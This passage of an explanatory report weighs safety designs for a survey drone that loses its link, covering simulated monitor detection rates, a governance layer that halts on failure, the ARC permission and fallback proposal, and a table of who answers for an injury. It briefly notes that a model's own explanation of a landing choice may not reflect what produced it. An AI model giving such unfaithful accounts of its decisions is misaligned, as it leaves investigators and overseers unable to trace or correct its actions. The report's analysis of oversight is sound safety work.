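The comparison supports monitoring throughout an action, but the detection rate is weak evidence of how well real sensors would perform. Qin and colleagues set the probability that the simulated monitor would detect each violation. These probabilities averaged 60%, so a result of 61.3% was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that this could look circular. Detection rose to 96.4% at the highest setting, but they warn that higher sensitivity also means more false alarms.

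The monitor detected nearby people just 24.8% of the time, mostly because it is designed to check for them only under the settings for spaces shared with people.

If the layer were adapted to the survey drone, it could stop the drone from landing near people and send it to a rally point. However, an operator who had chosen settings for empty farmland might have unknowingly switched off the detection of people. The layer also couldn't get a person's approval for the landing, so it would have to treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. When Qin and colleagues removed the human approval step in their experiment, the share of unauthorised actions blocked fell from 97.2% to 79.3%.

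If the governance layer crashes, the default is to halt all actions. That may suit a robot arm, though Qin and colleagues concede that it could cause failures in time-critical work. A drone in flight would need a simple landing rule that works without the layer.

### Permission and responsibility

*ARC*, the September 2026 proposal for robots in places such as care homes, says that "capability is not permission". Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, and has a named responsible person. A robot permitted to deliver meals in one care home would need a new permission to do so in another.

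The survey drone could follow *ARC*'s five fallback steps (secure, announce, withdraw, notify, wait) if it had a siren and a separate channel for notifying the responsible person. If it flew to base, it would have little energy left to hover while it waited, but it could land at an alternate site 1 km away and wait on the ground.

This fixed response can still cover unforeseen events. The drone only has to detect that it can't land normally and withdraw to a safe position chosen before take-off, whatever the reason people have gathered. Most of the judgement therefore goes into choosing that position.

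A robot would start with a provisional permission under supervision. To work with more autonomy near people in a care home, for example, it would have to meet these thresholds:

- At least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site.
- No more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour.
- At least 98% on a measure of whether it follows the fallback steps properly. Getting out of trouble by luck counts against it.
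- No unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss.

*ARC* describes the thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated empirically, and 400 hours is probably too short to test the intervention limit. The limit of 0.25 per 100 hours allows only one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the limit still has about a 41% chance of passing. Wybe Labs, the company behind *ARC*, also wrote two of the three assessments that *ARC* would require, so independent testing would be valuable.

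A minor injury or near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and an injury requiring treatment would revoke it. This would stop the survey drone from repeating a bad landing but would not help anyone it had already hurt.

The table suggests who should be held responsible first if the drone injured someone in the crowd. A court or regulator could disagree, and the operator would probably share responsibility in every case.

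| Design | Decision to examine | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed return rule | Landing at base without checking for people | The operator who set the rule |
| Model chooses the site | Trusting the model to recognise a crowd | The operator who approved it, and the developer if its tests were misleading |
| FORTRESS | The stored sites, danger phrases and distances | The engineers who configured and tested them |
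| Remote model on request | Leaving the landing to local software without a check for people | The engineers who divided the tasks |
| Cognitive guardrails | Leaving people out of the hard limits | The engineers who wrote the limits |
| Governance layer | The landing policy and the settings for the site | The policy's author, or whoever chose the settings |
| *ARC* | Permission to land there and the choice of safe position | The named responsible person |

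People make all of these decisions before the link fails, so they are still responsible when a model chooses the site, but their responsibility is harder to trace. An investigator can read a fixed rule to see why the drone landed where it did. If a model chose the site, the investigator may have only a log and the model's own explanation, which may not reflect what produced the choice. *ARC* proposes testing whether a robot's stated reasons match its behaviour.

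However, a rule can be easy to trace and still be bad. An operator could show that the drone followed an approved procedure exactly, but that wouldn't make the people under it any safer. The operator should also have to explain why the procedure didn't include a check for people, since a crowd at a landing site is easy to foresee.

*Assured autonomy* proposes giving a machine more freedom only where each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and a clearly assigned person to take over. If the link is lost, that person can't take over, so the machine has to rely on the signal and the planned response.

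A sensible arrangement for the survey drone would be a fixed rule against landing near people and two stored alternate landing sites. The drone would use an onboard model to choose another site only if it couldn't use the base or either alternate. The operator would still be responsible for allowing the model to choose, but the drone would rarely depend on the model.
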